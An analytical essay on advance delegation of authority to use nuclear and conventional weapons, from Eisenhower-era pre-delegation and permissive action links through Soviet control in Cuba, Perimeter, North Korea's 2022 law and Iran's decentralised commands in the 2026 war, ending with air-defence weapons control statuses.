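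Whether Felt broke the rules depends on how far down he delegated. The 1957 authorization allowed delegation to the commanders of numbered fleets, such as the Seventh Fleet, where necessary. By December 1958, however, Eisenhower wanted to approve each grant at that level himself. If Felt had asked him, delegating to the Seventh Fleet's commander was proper. Ellsberg may mean this when he writes, in a passage from his book reproduced in the Green Party's *The Doomsday Machine Summary*, that the top commanders sub-delegated with Eisenhower's authorization. Any grant below the fleet commander went beyond the 1957 text, and Ellsberg says that majors and colonels came to believe they could decide.

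Ellsberg's documents can't settle the matter because he no longer has them. He gave his nuclear papers to his brother, who buried them in a rubbish dump in Tarrytown, New York, where a tropical storm displaced the ground and the markers. He wrote his 2017 book from surviving notes and memory. *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, a newspaper report from the Carter years, describes him telling a news conference much the same story and adding that he had seen an authorization to the Pacific commander in Eisenhower's handwriting. Some details differ from a later version, in which a major in South Korea had 10 aircraft rather than 12. But Ellsberg described the delegation to top commanders two decades before the government released documents that proved it, which is a good reason to take him seriously about lower levels of command.

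The major commanded a small air base at Kunsan, and each of his aircraft carried a 1.1-megaton bomb. By Ellsberg's account, he was under orders not to launch them, even on an alert, because the base was so close to communist territory. The major said he would launch them anyway if he thought they were in danger, because he had to protect his men. They would fly to their holding point, possibly out of radio range within minutes, and wait for an order to continue to their targets. Ellsberg asked what would happen if no order came. The major thought they would come back, or "most of them" would, then added that if one went on to its target, the others might as well go too.

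This was a different failure from Felt's. In the later telling, the major was describing a plan to disobey and did not claim to have the president's permission. He could carry it out because he had armed aircraft and nothing to stop them taking off. Eisenhower's limits could not restrain him, because an officer of his rank would never have seen them. The military had a rule that no one person could act alone with a nuclear weapon, but Ellsberg says he found ways around it everywhere he went.

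Under the 1959 instructions, a radio failure alone did not permit anyone to fire. There also had to be an attack of one of the listed kinds. But in the Pacific, radio contact failed every day, and during those hours a mistaken report of an attack could have made it seem that both conditions were met.

In the first weeks of the Kennedy administration, Ellsberg told Bundy what he had found. In Democracy Now!'s *The Doomsday Machine* he recalls that the delegation to theatre commanders shocked Bundy. But Kennedy kept it, and according to Ellsberg he did not stop the sub-delegation either. Ellsberg says this was because Kennedy did not want to appear to overrule Eisenhower, the great commander of the Second World War.

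Practice in Europe seems to have been stricter. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* describes the Partridge report, a review of nuclear arrangements there that reached Kennedy's officials. The report found that units with nuclear weapons had orders not to fire them, or even make final preparations, without specific authority from the head of the European Command. During the Cuban missile crisis, General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, held advance permission to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe, but on paper, at least, that permission did not extend to anyone below him.

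### What the generals said

Not all the top commanders who held this authority saw it as Eisenhower did. Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command for most of the 1950s, had argued in 1950 that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington. Feaver and Geers write that he later believed he had gained this authority in practice. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing their aircraft for an attack, he would "knock the shit out of them" before they left the ground. No advance permission on record covered such a strike. The May 1957 authorization allowed retaliation only after a nuclear attack on the United States, and the detailed instructions needed to carry it out did not yet exist.

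His successor, Thomas Power, told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons, which fairly describes what his instructions gave him. The doubts about Power concerned his character. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, the strategist William Kaufmann recalled that a briefing broke down after he answered Power with a joke. Some hours later, three other generals came to Kaufmann's quarters and told him that Power's behaviour had appalled them. Kaufmann added that other people thought Power was a strange choice for that command.

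Every safeguard described so far depends on the commander wanting to stay within his limits. LeMay's remark is the clearest evidence that this was not a safe assumption, although he did not act on it.

### Locks on the weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. Kennedy ordered the first large programme on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The programme covered all American nuclear weapons in or bound for NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would fire them.

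The original motive for putting locks on nuclear weapons was control over allies, according to the computer scientist Bellovin (2004), and pre-delegation was not the main reason. Kennedy and Bundy had stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until there was a plan for locks. The National Security Archive quotes official fears of "an ally seizing a weapon" or of "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, set out four things that a lock might do, in rising order of difficulty:

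1. Stop a deranged individual.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle.
4. Keep a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it.

He wrote that existing precautions dealt with part of the first problem. The fourth problem needed a weapon that would destroy itself if anyone tampered with it, and nobody had built one. He thought the available equipment would give "probably decisive" protection against a deranged individual and would deter troops from using the weapons without permission.

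The equipment was fairly crude. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take one would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. For short-range missiles and nuclear artillery shells, troops would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no solution for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon that was too small to fit easily with a lock and might be stationed close to the front. The version Kennedy chose would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Bellovin quotes a later designer who wanted PALs to be extremely hard to bypass.

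Locks conflict with pre-delegation whenever somebody above the commander keeps the code. If Washington keeps the code for the bombs in West Germany and a surprise attack destroys Washington, the commander in Europe has valid written permission to reply but cannot arm the bombs. Giving him the code in advance would let him act on that permission, but it would also bring back the danger that Feaver and Geers describe, of an improper order that looks genuine.

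Wiesner's memorandum points to a partial solution. The military could hold the code "at any echelon of command", he wrote. If the commander in Europe has the code and his subordinates do not, the lock does not restrain him, but it keeps an officer like the major at Kunsan from arming a bomb on his own. A lock could thus enforce Eisenhower's wish to control sub-delegation, at whatever level the president chose.

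A president could also change which level of command held the code. In quiet times it might stay at a high headquarters, and if war looked likely he could release it to the American officer guarding the weapons. Wiesner noted that this would return the weapons to the readiness and degree of control they had before the locks. Releasing the code works only if the crisis gives some warning and communications still work when the president decides. After a surprise attack, how usable the weapons were would depend on the last decision made about the codes.

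The 1962 order covered only NATO. It did not apply to the Pacific bases where Ellsberg had found authority spreading, or to Strategic Air Command's bombers and missiles in the United States. Ellsberg says that the Air Force resisted locks on its missiles, and that the Navy kept them off its submarines until the 1990s because it feared a submarine might be unable to receive the code. He also relays a story from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer. McNamara had ordered a coded lock for those missiles, but the Air Force set every code to eight zeros and told crews to leave it there. McNamara was furious when he learned of this long after leaving office. If Blair's account is right, the president believed in a lock that gave him no control while the codes stayed at zero.

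### Was there a better way?

Any nuclear power needs to settle who gives the order if the president is dead. In the United States, the Constitution and a 1947 law hand power to the vice president, then the Speaker of the House, then the president pro tempore of the Senate, and then the cabinet in the order in which Congress created the departments. Feaver and Geers doubt that this succession would work in a nuclear war. One attack could kill most of these people or cut them off, and few of the survivors would know anything about the war plans. A 1978 Defense Science Board study, which they quote, found that a president caught in Washington could command the forces until he died there or try to escape, "but not both".

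Another answer is to let military command pass from the president to the defence secretary, then to the highest-ranking officer, and so on down. This is quicker, but Feaver and Geers doubt that civilians would agree to hand so much power to the military automatically, or that the Supreme Court would allow it. They also foresee "multiple presidents". If a defence secretary loses contact, a general takes over, and the secretary's line then comes back for ten minutes, both may give orders in good faith.

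Pre-delegation avoids some of this. The general acts legally, because the authority comes from the president's own order. The terms can be as narrow as the president likes, and civilians regain control once contact is restored. Pre-delegation is also "essentially free", as Feaver and Geers put it, whereas communications hardened against every possible attack would be prohibitively expensive, if anyone could build them.

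Feaver and Geers also warn that pre-delegation makes a president rely on the complete integrity of each commander. Officers whose forces are under attack may feel that they must use their weapons or lose them, while civilians might accept the loss of a division to keep a war small. Nobody can write good instructions for a situation that they can barely imagine. Commanders need enough latitude for the permission to be useful, but too much is frightening with nuclear weapons. Feaver and Geers find the case much stronger for defensive weapons such as nuclear anti-aircraft missiles. These have only a short time to work, and they would explode mostly over the United States and Canada, which puts less pressure on an enemy to escalate.

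The comparison with succession and devolution favours pre-delegation only if the president is dead or out of reach, because that is the problem those two arrangements address. If he is alive but slow to decide, the alternative is to wait for him. The permission to defend forces overseas let a commander act without waiting, so the president gave up civilian control in return for speed in a battle that might still have stayed conventional. Calling the arrangement free also counts only budget spending and leaves out the risk of an unwanted nuclear war.

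### What the absence of a launch proves

No American commander ever fired a nuclear weapon under advance authority, but only occasions that tested the safeguards can show whether they worked.

The daily outages in the Pacific were a rough test of whether commanders would hold fire when cut off. If contact failed once a day for three years, they went through about 1,100 outages without a launch. A common statistical rule of thumb divides three by the number of trials to find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a record with no failures. Here that rate is about 0.3 per cent per outage, which at one outage a day would still mean about one launch a year. Better evidence is that nobody is known to have come close to launching during an ordinary outage, which suggests that officers did not treat silence alone as a sign of attack. Secrecy weakens even this evidence, since a near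 miss on a remote base might never have reached the archives.

An outage during a convincing report of attack would have been a much harder test, but no such case is known. The advance permissions were in force during the Cuban missile crisis, but the Soviet Union did not attack the United States or American forces in Europe. During the false alarm of 1979, the telephones worked. We therefore cannot use the record to put a useful limit on how often a commander who was cut off and misinformed would have fired. McNamara's objection that a commander might mistake an accident for an attack would have stood however many years passed without incident.

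## What happens when leaders are killed or cut off and advance orders take over?

Eisenhower's instructions foresaw an enemy killing the American president or cutting him off, which has never happened. On 28 February 2026, the first day of a war with the United States and Israel, air strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several top commanders. Iranian units kept firing missiles and drones, and the foreign minister said they were following general instructions given in advance. The war is the fullest test so far of how such instructions work after leaders are killed, although the weapons were conventional. The Soviet Union and North Korea made nuclear preparations for the same danger. In 1962, Soviet leaders considered giving their general in Cuba advance authority to fire, hesitated, and then forbade him to use it.

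### Soviet nuclear weapons in Cuba

Along with the missiles that caused the Cuban crisis, which could reach American cities, the Soviet Union sent Cuba smaller, tactical nuclear weapons to fight off an invasion. American intelligence never found their warheads. According to the National Security Archive (2013), the Soviet Union shipped 98 of these warheads home in December 1962. Eighty were for FKR cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 were for Luna battlefield rockets, and six were bombs for IL-28 aircraft. An American attack might well have cut communications between Moscow and General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet force in Cuba.

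Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, and Matvei Zakharov, the chief of the general staff, signed Pliyev's orders on 8 September. *Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces* (Malinovsky and Zakharov, 1962) reserved the decision to go into combat for the Soviet government. The long-range missiles could fire only "upon signal from Moscow", and the cruise-missile regiment facing the American naval base at Guantánamo needed a signal from the General Staff, but Pliyev himself could send the anti-aircraft missiles and fighters into action. The orders specified no signal for the Luna rockets, which moved with the infantry and could carry conventional or nuclear warheads.

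A second document with the same date would have given Pliyev authority over the tactical weapons, but Malinovsky never signed it. According to Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, the authority would have applied only if American troops were invading, Pliyev had lost contact with Moscow, and every other means of defence had proved insufficient. This was narrower than Eisenhower's permission to defend forces overseas, which a commander could use while the president was alive and could be reached.

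Kramer concludes that Pliyev therefore never had any authority of his own, even to release warheads from storage. But General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the main planners of the deployment, said at a 1992 conference in Havana that Malinovsky had given commanders the same permission orally before they left for Cuba, and other Soviet veterans have agreed. The National Security Archive thinks that Malinovsky wanted to grant the authority but that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had probably not approved it.

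Moscow tightened control as the crisis grew. On 22 October, the day Kennedy revealed that he knew about the missiles, Malinovsky told Pliyev, code-named Pavlov, to prepare to repel a landing using all his troops except the long-range missile division and "all Beloborodov's cargo", which meant the nuclear warheads (Malinovsky 1962, *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*). Four days later, according to Kramer, Pliyev reported that he had decided to move warheads closer to their missiles. He asked Moscow to approve the move and to let him ready the tactical missiles for launch if the Americans invaded. Moscow immediately refused both requests.

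At 16:30 on 27 October, Malinovsky (1962) sent the most explicit order: "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons" without orders from Moscow. He named missiles, FKRs, Lunas and aircraft, and told Pliyev to confirm receipt. Kramer, writing seven years before Russia declassified the telegrams, dates the categorical bans to 22 and 25 October, but the published texts date the explicit one to the 27th.

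The National Security Archive treats this ban as indirect support for Gribkov, since Moscow would have had less need to forbid something no commander thought he could do. That is possible, but the word "confirm" suggests that Malinovsky was repeating an existing rule, and Pliyev's request the day before gave him reason enough to repeat it. The request does not show that Pliyev lacked authority, because the unsigned document would have let him decide for himself only if he lost contact with Moscow, and on 26 October he was still in contact.

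So Pliyev had no written permission. He may have had spoken permission, but if so, it ended on 27 October at the latest. The ban made no exception for lost communications. Moscow could withdraw the authority easily because it had only one commander to tell and the cable to reach him still worked.

The National Security Archive still concludes that Soviet troops would very probably have used tactical nuclear weapons in their first salvo against an American landing. After 27 October, that would have meant disobeying orders, but nothing on the weapons would have stopped them. The Archive believes that the long-range missiles needed codes from Moscow and the tactical weapons did not. But Kramer points out that the warheads were stored separately and that Pliyev would have needed the cooperation of troops throughout the chain of command.

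On the same day, a Soviet anti-aircraft crew shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Cuba. Air defence was the one force that Moscow had left in the local commander's hands. Kramer writes that the rules allowed Soviet troops to fire only at aircraft carrying out an attack. Nobody in Moscow was sure what had happened, and Khrushchev wrongly thought that Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, had ordered Soviet troops to fire. The next day, Malinovsky told Pliyev that he had been too hasty.

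Kramer argues that the crisis strengthened Moscow's preference for central control. Castro had urged a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba, and Pliyev had seemed willing to use his weapons. Before the crisis, the Soviet Union had begun to supply its East European allies with missiles and aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons, while Soviet troops kept all the warheads. The crisis effectively ruled out giving those allies any say in the use of those warheads.

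### Submarine B-59

Malinovsky's list of forbidden weapons did not include torpedoes. Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that unreliable communications and failing equipment may have led the submarines' commanders more than once to consider using tactical nuclear weapons. The best-known case is that of B-59, under Captain Valentin Savitsky.

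American records show that US Navy ships and aircraft tracked B-59 on 27 October, dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface, and saw it come up that evening. The evidence for what happened among the Soviet officers is their later recollections, which disagree.

Vadim Orlov, who headed the radio intercept unit on B-59, told his story to the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi. In *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002), Orlov recalls Savitsky shouting, "We're going to blast them now!" Savitsky then controlled himself, consulted two other officers and decided to surface. One of them was Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, who was travelling on board.

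Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced. In a 2012 interview summarised by the National Security Archive, he said that searchlights and gunfire from American aircraft made Savitsky think war had begun. Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still above, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, and called the captain back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

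Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, in 1997. He described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the tower and firing more than 300 shells. He said the captain could have dived by instinct, and that nobody would then have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at the submarine or past it. He did not say Savitsky gave the order, and he left out his own part. He resented the press story as an attack on the navy, so he had a reason to play the incident down.

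Several men from the submarine and the brigade remembered Savitsky wanting to fire, so he probably did, at least for a moment. The evidence that B-59 came within moments of launching is weaker. Apart from Arkhipov, none of the men whose accounts survive saw the exchange on the conning tower, and the report the submarine commanders drafted that December left the incident out.

B-59 is still the closest known case to a situation American commanders never faced, in which an officer is cut off from his superiors and has what looks like good evidence of an attack. Arkhipov's point about the dive explains the danger. On the surface, the officers could watch for another minute and learn that they were wrong, but underwater the captain would have had only his mistaken belief to go on. In the National Security Archive's reading, a captain at war was certainly authorised to use his weapons. If so,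 his authority depended on his belief that war had begun, which he might have had no way to check.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a system that would allow retaliation even if an attack killed the entire Soviet leadership. Western writers often call it Dead Hand. It went into service in the 1980s. Bruce Blair revealed the first details in 1993, and the journalist Nicholas Thompson published a longer account in *Wired* in 2009.

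By Thompson's account, Perimeter normally lay half-dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions. According to *the dead hand* (Smith, 2009), its sensors measured heat, ground shock, sound, atmospheric pressure and radioactivity. If the readings indicated a nuclear strike, the system checked whether any link to the war room of the General Staff still worked. The next steps come from HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki and a weak source. If a link was live and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed without more signs of attack, Perimeter shut itself down, on the assumption that officials were alive to decide. If the links were dead, it passed authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

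Perimeter thus needed a decision to switch it on, physical evidence of explosions and a loss of contact, all together. That was stricter in one way than Eisenhower's instructions to the Atlantic commander, who could treat silence as evidence of an attack. But Perimeter was much looser about who held the authority. Eisenhower had limited it to a handful of senior commanders, whereas Thompson told KPBS (2009) that Perimeter would leave the decision to "some junior official in a bunker".

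That officer could refuse to launch, which is a real safeguard. But he would be underground, out of contact with his superiors, and dependent on the same sensors and dead communication lines that had triggered his authority. McNamara's objection to American pre-delegation applied here too. An accidental nuclear explosion near the Soviet command centres during a crisis could have produced the heat, the shock and the broken links together, and the officer might have had no evidence against an attack.

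Thompson also reported an argument that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. Before it, the Soviet plan was to launch on warning, so leaders would have had to order retaliation in the minutes between a radar alarm and the missiles' arrival. If the alarm was false, they would have started the war. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even after his death can wait to see whether anything explodes. The American false alarm of 1979 shows why the extra time could matter.

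The argument depends on Soviet leaders believing that Perimeter would work. Smith reports that declassified interviews with former Soviet officials revealed doubts about its reliability, and that some questioned whether it was ever fully deployed. The argument also depends on the leaders having switched Perimeter on before the alarm came. If a surprise attack came when tensions were low and the system was off, they would have faced the same choice as without it.

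The system's secrecy fits this account of its purpose, since a weapon the enemy has never heard of cannot deter him but can still calm the leaders who own it. Thompson said that the Soviet government never told Shultz about the system. Guy Raz, who interviewed Thompson for KPBS, said that Shultz and James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, had thought it a fantasy. Thompson replied that they believed in it once they saw evidence. Soviet officials may also have kept it secret simply because they kept most nuclear matters secret.

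A person may not always have been part of the chain. Smith writes that the same interviews raised the possibility that Perimeter could have been fully automatic. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* instead compares it to an American system of rockets that would have broadcast launch orders to surviving forces, but only if someone decided to use it. The version with a crew in a bunker seems more likely, because the fullest accounts agree on it. But those accounts rest on interviews, and a 2009 summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation still called the system "alleged".

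### North Korea's law and constitution

A North Korean law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over the country's nuclear weapons. It adds that if a hostile attack places his command and control "in danger", "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. South Korea and the United States had simulated strikes on the North Korean leadership in joint exercises. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, interprets the provision as a message to them that killing Kim would not protect them from his weapons.

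The condition for firing is looser than any known from Perimeter or the American rules on retaliation. Kim does not have to be dead or out of contact, and the attack does not have to be nuclear. A conventional missile that hit a communications bunker might be enough. It is unclear who would have to judge that the danger was real. "Automatically" could mean that a machine fires, but it could equally mean that officers carry out a prepared plan without waiting for another order.

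In May 2026 the South Korean government released the text of a revised North Korean constitution. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) prints the old and new versions side by side. Article 89 now gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, who is Kim, and adds that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state's nuclear command organisation. Some press reports took the constitution to require an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy killed Kim, but Article 89 does not require this.

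The article thus lets Kim delegate his authority, but it does not order a strike or mention his death. The Institute for the Study of War says in its discussion that the chairman "should" delegate, although its table has "may". 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) also describes delegation as an option. Even "should" would only determine who holds the authority, without ordering anyone to fire. The press version seems to combine the permission in the constitution with the automatic strike in the 2022 law.

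Specialists disagree about how much has changed. The Institute for the Study of War calls this North Korea's first mention of delegation in nuclear command, and thinks the country may be moving to a less centralised system. 38 North thinks it highly probable that the article only makes existing war plans public, and says that the 2022 law already provided for such a transfer. 38 North's reading is more convincing, because a strike that goes ahead when Kim cannot order it already requires somebody else to act.

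It is also unclear how much the change would help North Korea in a war. By one estimate, in 38 North's *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026), the country has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons, and it has been spreading them over more kinds of launcher. The Institute for the Study of War notes that mobile units hiding in remote areas may lose contact with central command. Giving authority to a central nuclear command would not solve this, because a crew that cannot receive orders from Kim may not be able to receive them from the nuclear command either. Kim would have to delegate authority much further down, and nobody outside the country knows whether he is willing to, since he has built a political system around his personal control.

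### Iran's provincial commands

Iran's leaders began preparing for the loss of their capital after they watched Saddam Hussein's forces collapse in 2003. The work fell to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (the Guards), which is separate from the regular army and answers directly to the supreme leader. According to The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026), the Guards announced a decentralised "mosaic defence" in 2005 and reorganised themselves into 31 commands. Each had its own intelligence, weapons stocks and command system, and could call on the Basij, a volunteer militia. The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'* credits the design to Mohammad Ali Jafari, who led the Guards from 2007 to 2019.

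RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* dates the reorganisation to around 2009 and says each of the 31 provinces has its own headquarters. Farzin Nadimi, a defence specialist at the Washington Institute, told RFE/RL that the aim was to help provincial forces resist an invading army. Those forces could keep fighting if they lost contact with Tehran.

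A commander defending his own province needs little guidance about targets, because the enemy is the invading army. In 2026, Iran was attacked from the air and replied with missiles and drones against Israel, American bases and energy plants around the Persian Gulf. Advance instructions for this war therefore had to settle questions of foreign policy that hardly arise in defending a province, such as which neighbouring countries to hit.

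Reuters, drawing on six Iranian and regional sources, reported in the first week that the Guards had expected an attack on their leadership and had passed authority far down the ranks before it came (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). Reza Talaeinik, the deputy defence minister, said on television that each commander had also named successors reaching three ranks down. Unlike these succession plans, the advance delegation let units act before a new commander could reach them.

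The strikes of 28 February killed the head of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, Mohammad Pakpour, as well as the defence minister and the chief of staff. Ahmad Vahidi took over the Guards. On 1 March the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that the country's military units were "independent and somewhat isolated" and were acting on general instructions they already had.

After Iranian weapons hit Oman, Araghchi attributed the strikes to a mistake by autonomous units that the leadership could not reach directly, the Soufan Center reports. Iran had reason to know this risk, because in 2020 an air-defence crew that failed to reach its superiors shot down a Ukrainian airliner, Flight PS752, over Tehran. Araghchi did not say which units had fired on Oman, what their instructions allowed, or what would end their authority to fire.

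Other unexplained attacks followed. On 4 March, Turkey, a NATO member, said it had intercepted an Iranian ballistic missile near its border. The next day Azerbaijan accused Iran of sending drones against an airport in its Nakhchivan region. This time the head of Iran's armed forces did not blame isolated units but denied both attacks, in a statement RFE/RL describes as unusually direct.

### Firing after the ceasefire

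On 7 April the United States and Iran agreed to stop fighting for two weeks. At least one American B-52 bomber then returned to its base in England with weapons still under its wings, apparently because commanders had called off the mission. Iran's forces did not stop as promptly. The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) collected reports from the next day that Israel had come under several waves of missiles after the announcement, and that Kuwait had counted more than two dozen drones from eight in the morning. Kuwait also reported attacks on oil facilities, power stations and desalination plants. The Washington Examiner's *How Iran has changed from the start of the war* (2026) adds that Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also reported Iranian fire within hours of the truce.

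At about one in the afternoon, a drone struck a pumping station on Saudi Arabia's main east-west oil pipeline. The report's sources did not identify who launched it. Iranian-backed militias in Iraq were also attacking from the desert near the Saudi and Kuwaiti borders that spring, so some of the fire on the Gulf states may not have come from Iran's own units.

Iran had warned on the day of the agreement that word would take time to reach its forces. The War Zone considered this plausible because many units were fighting under decentralised command, and American and Israeli attacks and an internet blackout had badly damaged Iran's ability to control them.

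The joke pointed to a real difficulty with relying on a message to end the authority to fire. Eisenhower's instructions were to lapse when a commander could reach the president again, but Araghchi's description does not suggest that Iran's general instructions had a similar clause. If they did not, a unit would go on firing until somebody told it to stop. The United States and Israel had spent more than five weeks killing the people who could give that order and destroying the equipment that could carry it. An attacker who expects to negotiate an end to a war has a reason to leave the other side's leaders able to reach their troops.

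### Who was in control?

If slow communication caused the launches after the ceasefire, they should have faded as the news spread, and this is roughly what happened. Within a day of the truce, the Washington Examiner described it as tenuous but apparently holding. In August the Institute for the Study of War (2026) wrote that Vahidi had reportedly argued in June for striking Israel, to press for an end to Israeli operations in Lebanon. By June, it seems, leaders were again the ones debating whether to fire. The explanation is open to doubt because the warning about delays came from Iran itself, and a government that planned to break the truce for a day would have wanted the same excuse.

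Disobedience would mean that a unit received the order to stop and fired anyway, and no public report documents such a case. The closest evidence is an account in anti-regime media, which the Institute for the Study of War cites, that President Masoud Pezeshkian criticised Vahidi and Ali Abdollahi Aliabadi, the head of the general staff, for "unilaterally" escalating strikes on Gulf states. If this is true, the escalation came from the top of the armed forces, not from a junior officer who had lost contact with command. It would not necessarily have been disobedience either, because the Guards answer to the supreme leader and could defy the president's wishes without breaking an order from their own superior.

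The third possibility is that Iran's leaders wanted the strikes and blamed isolated units to deny responsibility. Araghchi's explanation was convenient for a diplomat who had to deal with Oman. But in giving it, he also told Iran's enemies that its leadership had lost touch with some of its forces, which would be a strange thing to invent in the first days of a war. He may have thought it worth saying because he was also boasting that bombing the capital could not stop Iran from fighting.

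Stronger evidence of deniable attacks comes from Iraq later in the year. The Institute for the Study of War relays reports that the Guards ran cells of five to ten Iraqi militiamen who wore civilian clothes and launched drones at neighbouring countries. The cells bypassed their own militia leaders and reported directly to the head of the Guards' mission in Iraq, so they were under tight central control even though they looked independent. The details come from unnamed sources, though Reuters had reported something similar in June. The cells show that the Guards were willing to hide their role in attacks, but not that they had done so in Oman in March.

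Several specialists thought the centre was still in charge during the spring. The six sources who spoke to Reuters all said the Guards were involved in every major decision. Sascha Bruchmann of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told RFE/RL that the size of Iran's barrages implied a working command system. The size of the barrages is weaker evidence than it seems, because mosaic defence was supposed to let units keep firing without such a system. A unit with a stock of missiles and a list of targets could sustain a barrage for some time. A sudden change of targets across many provinces after a decision in Tehran would be better evidence.

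There were also signs of disorder. Kasra Aarabi, who studies the Guards at the policy group United Against Nuclear Iran, told Reuters that increasingly wild attacks on civilian targets in the Gulf might mean the command structure was starting to degrade. Reuters added that the attacks might also be part of a deliberate strategy to show that attacking Iran would have worldwide consequences. In late March, *The New York Times* reported that the strikes on commanders had made it harder for Iran to coordinate its retaliation.

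In the most likely account, the Guards' leaders chose a campaign against the Gulf states and kept control of its general direction, while local units had enough authority to fire without asking. A strike on Oman could then have been an honest mistake, and slow communication would be the best explanation for most of the launches on the first day of the truce. A log of when the ceasefire order reached each unit would settle the matter, but Iran has not published one.

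On this account, the Guards' leaders were responsible for the strikes on Oman even if they never chose Oman as a target. They had decided before the war how much freedom to give their units, and they had evidently not made sure that every unit knew which countries not to attack.

Advance authority served Iran's most important purpose, since killing the leadership did not stop the retaliation. Iran's leaders nevertheless seem to have concluded that they needed stronger central command. On 10 August 2026, after the war with the United States had resumed, the new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, ordered the armed forces to finish merging the general staff with the headquarters that runs wartime operations. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the aim is to coordinate the Guards with the regular army and to make wartime decisions faster. It is not publicly known whether provincial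 commanders have kept their advance authority, but leaders who may be killed on the first day of the next war have good reason to leave it in place.

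## How do air-defence units know what they may fire at without asking?

Iran has not published the general instructions that its provincial units followed in 2026, but the standing orders that American air-defence units work from are public and very short. The main one is the weapons control status, which a commander can send over a bad radio link in one word: free, tight or hold.

The U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) defines three weapons control statuses. Under weapons free, a crew may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. Under weapons tight, the normal status, it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile under the current rules of engagement. Under weapons hold, it may fire only in self-defence or when a higher authority orders it to.

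### One aircraft under each status

Suppose a battery guarding a fuel depot detects an aircraft 30 km away, flying straight toward the battery at 150 metres a second, so that it will be overhead in 200 seconds. The crew sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly military aircraft answer automatically, and gets no reply. An enemy would not reply, but neither would a friendly aircraft with broken equipment or yesterday's codes.

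On free, the crew may fire now. On tight, it needs a positive reason to call the aircraft hostile, and unless the rules of engagement count silence as one, the missing reply is not enough. On hold, it can track the aircraft, report it and wait for an order. The answers change as the crew learns more:

| What the crew knows | Free | Tight | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No IFF reply and no other identification | May fire | May not fire | May not fire |
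| The aircraft meets the criteria for hostile | May fire | May fire | Needs an order |
| The aircraft is friendly | May not fire | May not fire | May not fire |
| The aircraft is attacking the battery | May fire | May fire | May fire |

Weapons free and weapons tight differ only when the crew has not identified an aircraft. A crew on weapons free may then follow its orders exactly and shoot down a friendly pilot whose radio is broken, while a crew on weapons tight may let a bomber reach the depot. Choosing between Patriot's automatic and semi-automatic modes involves much the same trade-off, except that a crew on weapons free still has to decide to shoot, and a crew in automatic mode does not.

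An airliner fits awkwardly into this scheme because it belongs to neither side. A crew that recognises it as civilian has not, strictly speaking, identified it as friendly. The definition of weapons free deals with this by making permission to fire subject to the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks on civilians, but this protects an airliner only if the crew knows the aircraft is civilian.

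### What else limits the permission

A status applies to a particular area for a particular time. A commander might declare weapons free over a stretch of front line from two until four in the morning, when no friendly aircraft are due there, and keep weapons tight around an airport 50 km behind it. Only the area air defence commander, or a subordinate given that power by the commander, may set the status. An earlier manual from the U.S. Army (2020) explains that an army battery commander does not control the battery's fire, because its missiles fly through airspace that other services also use.

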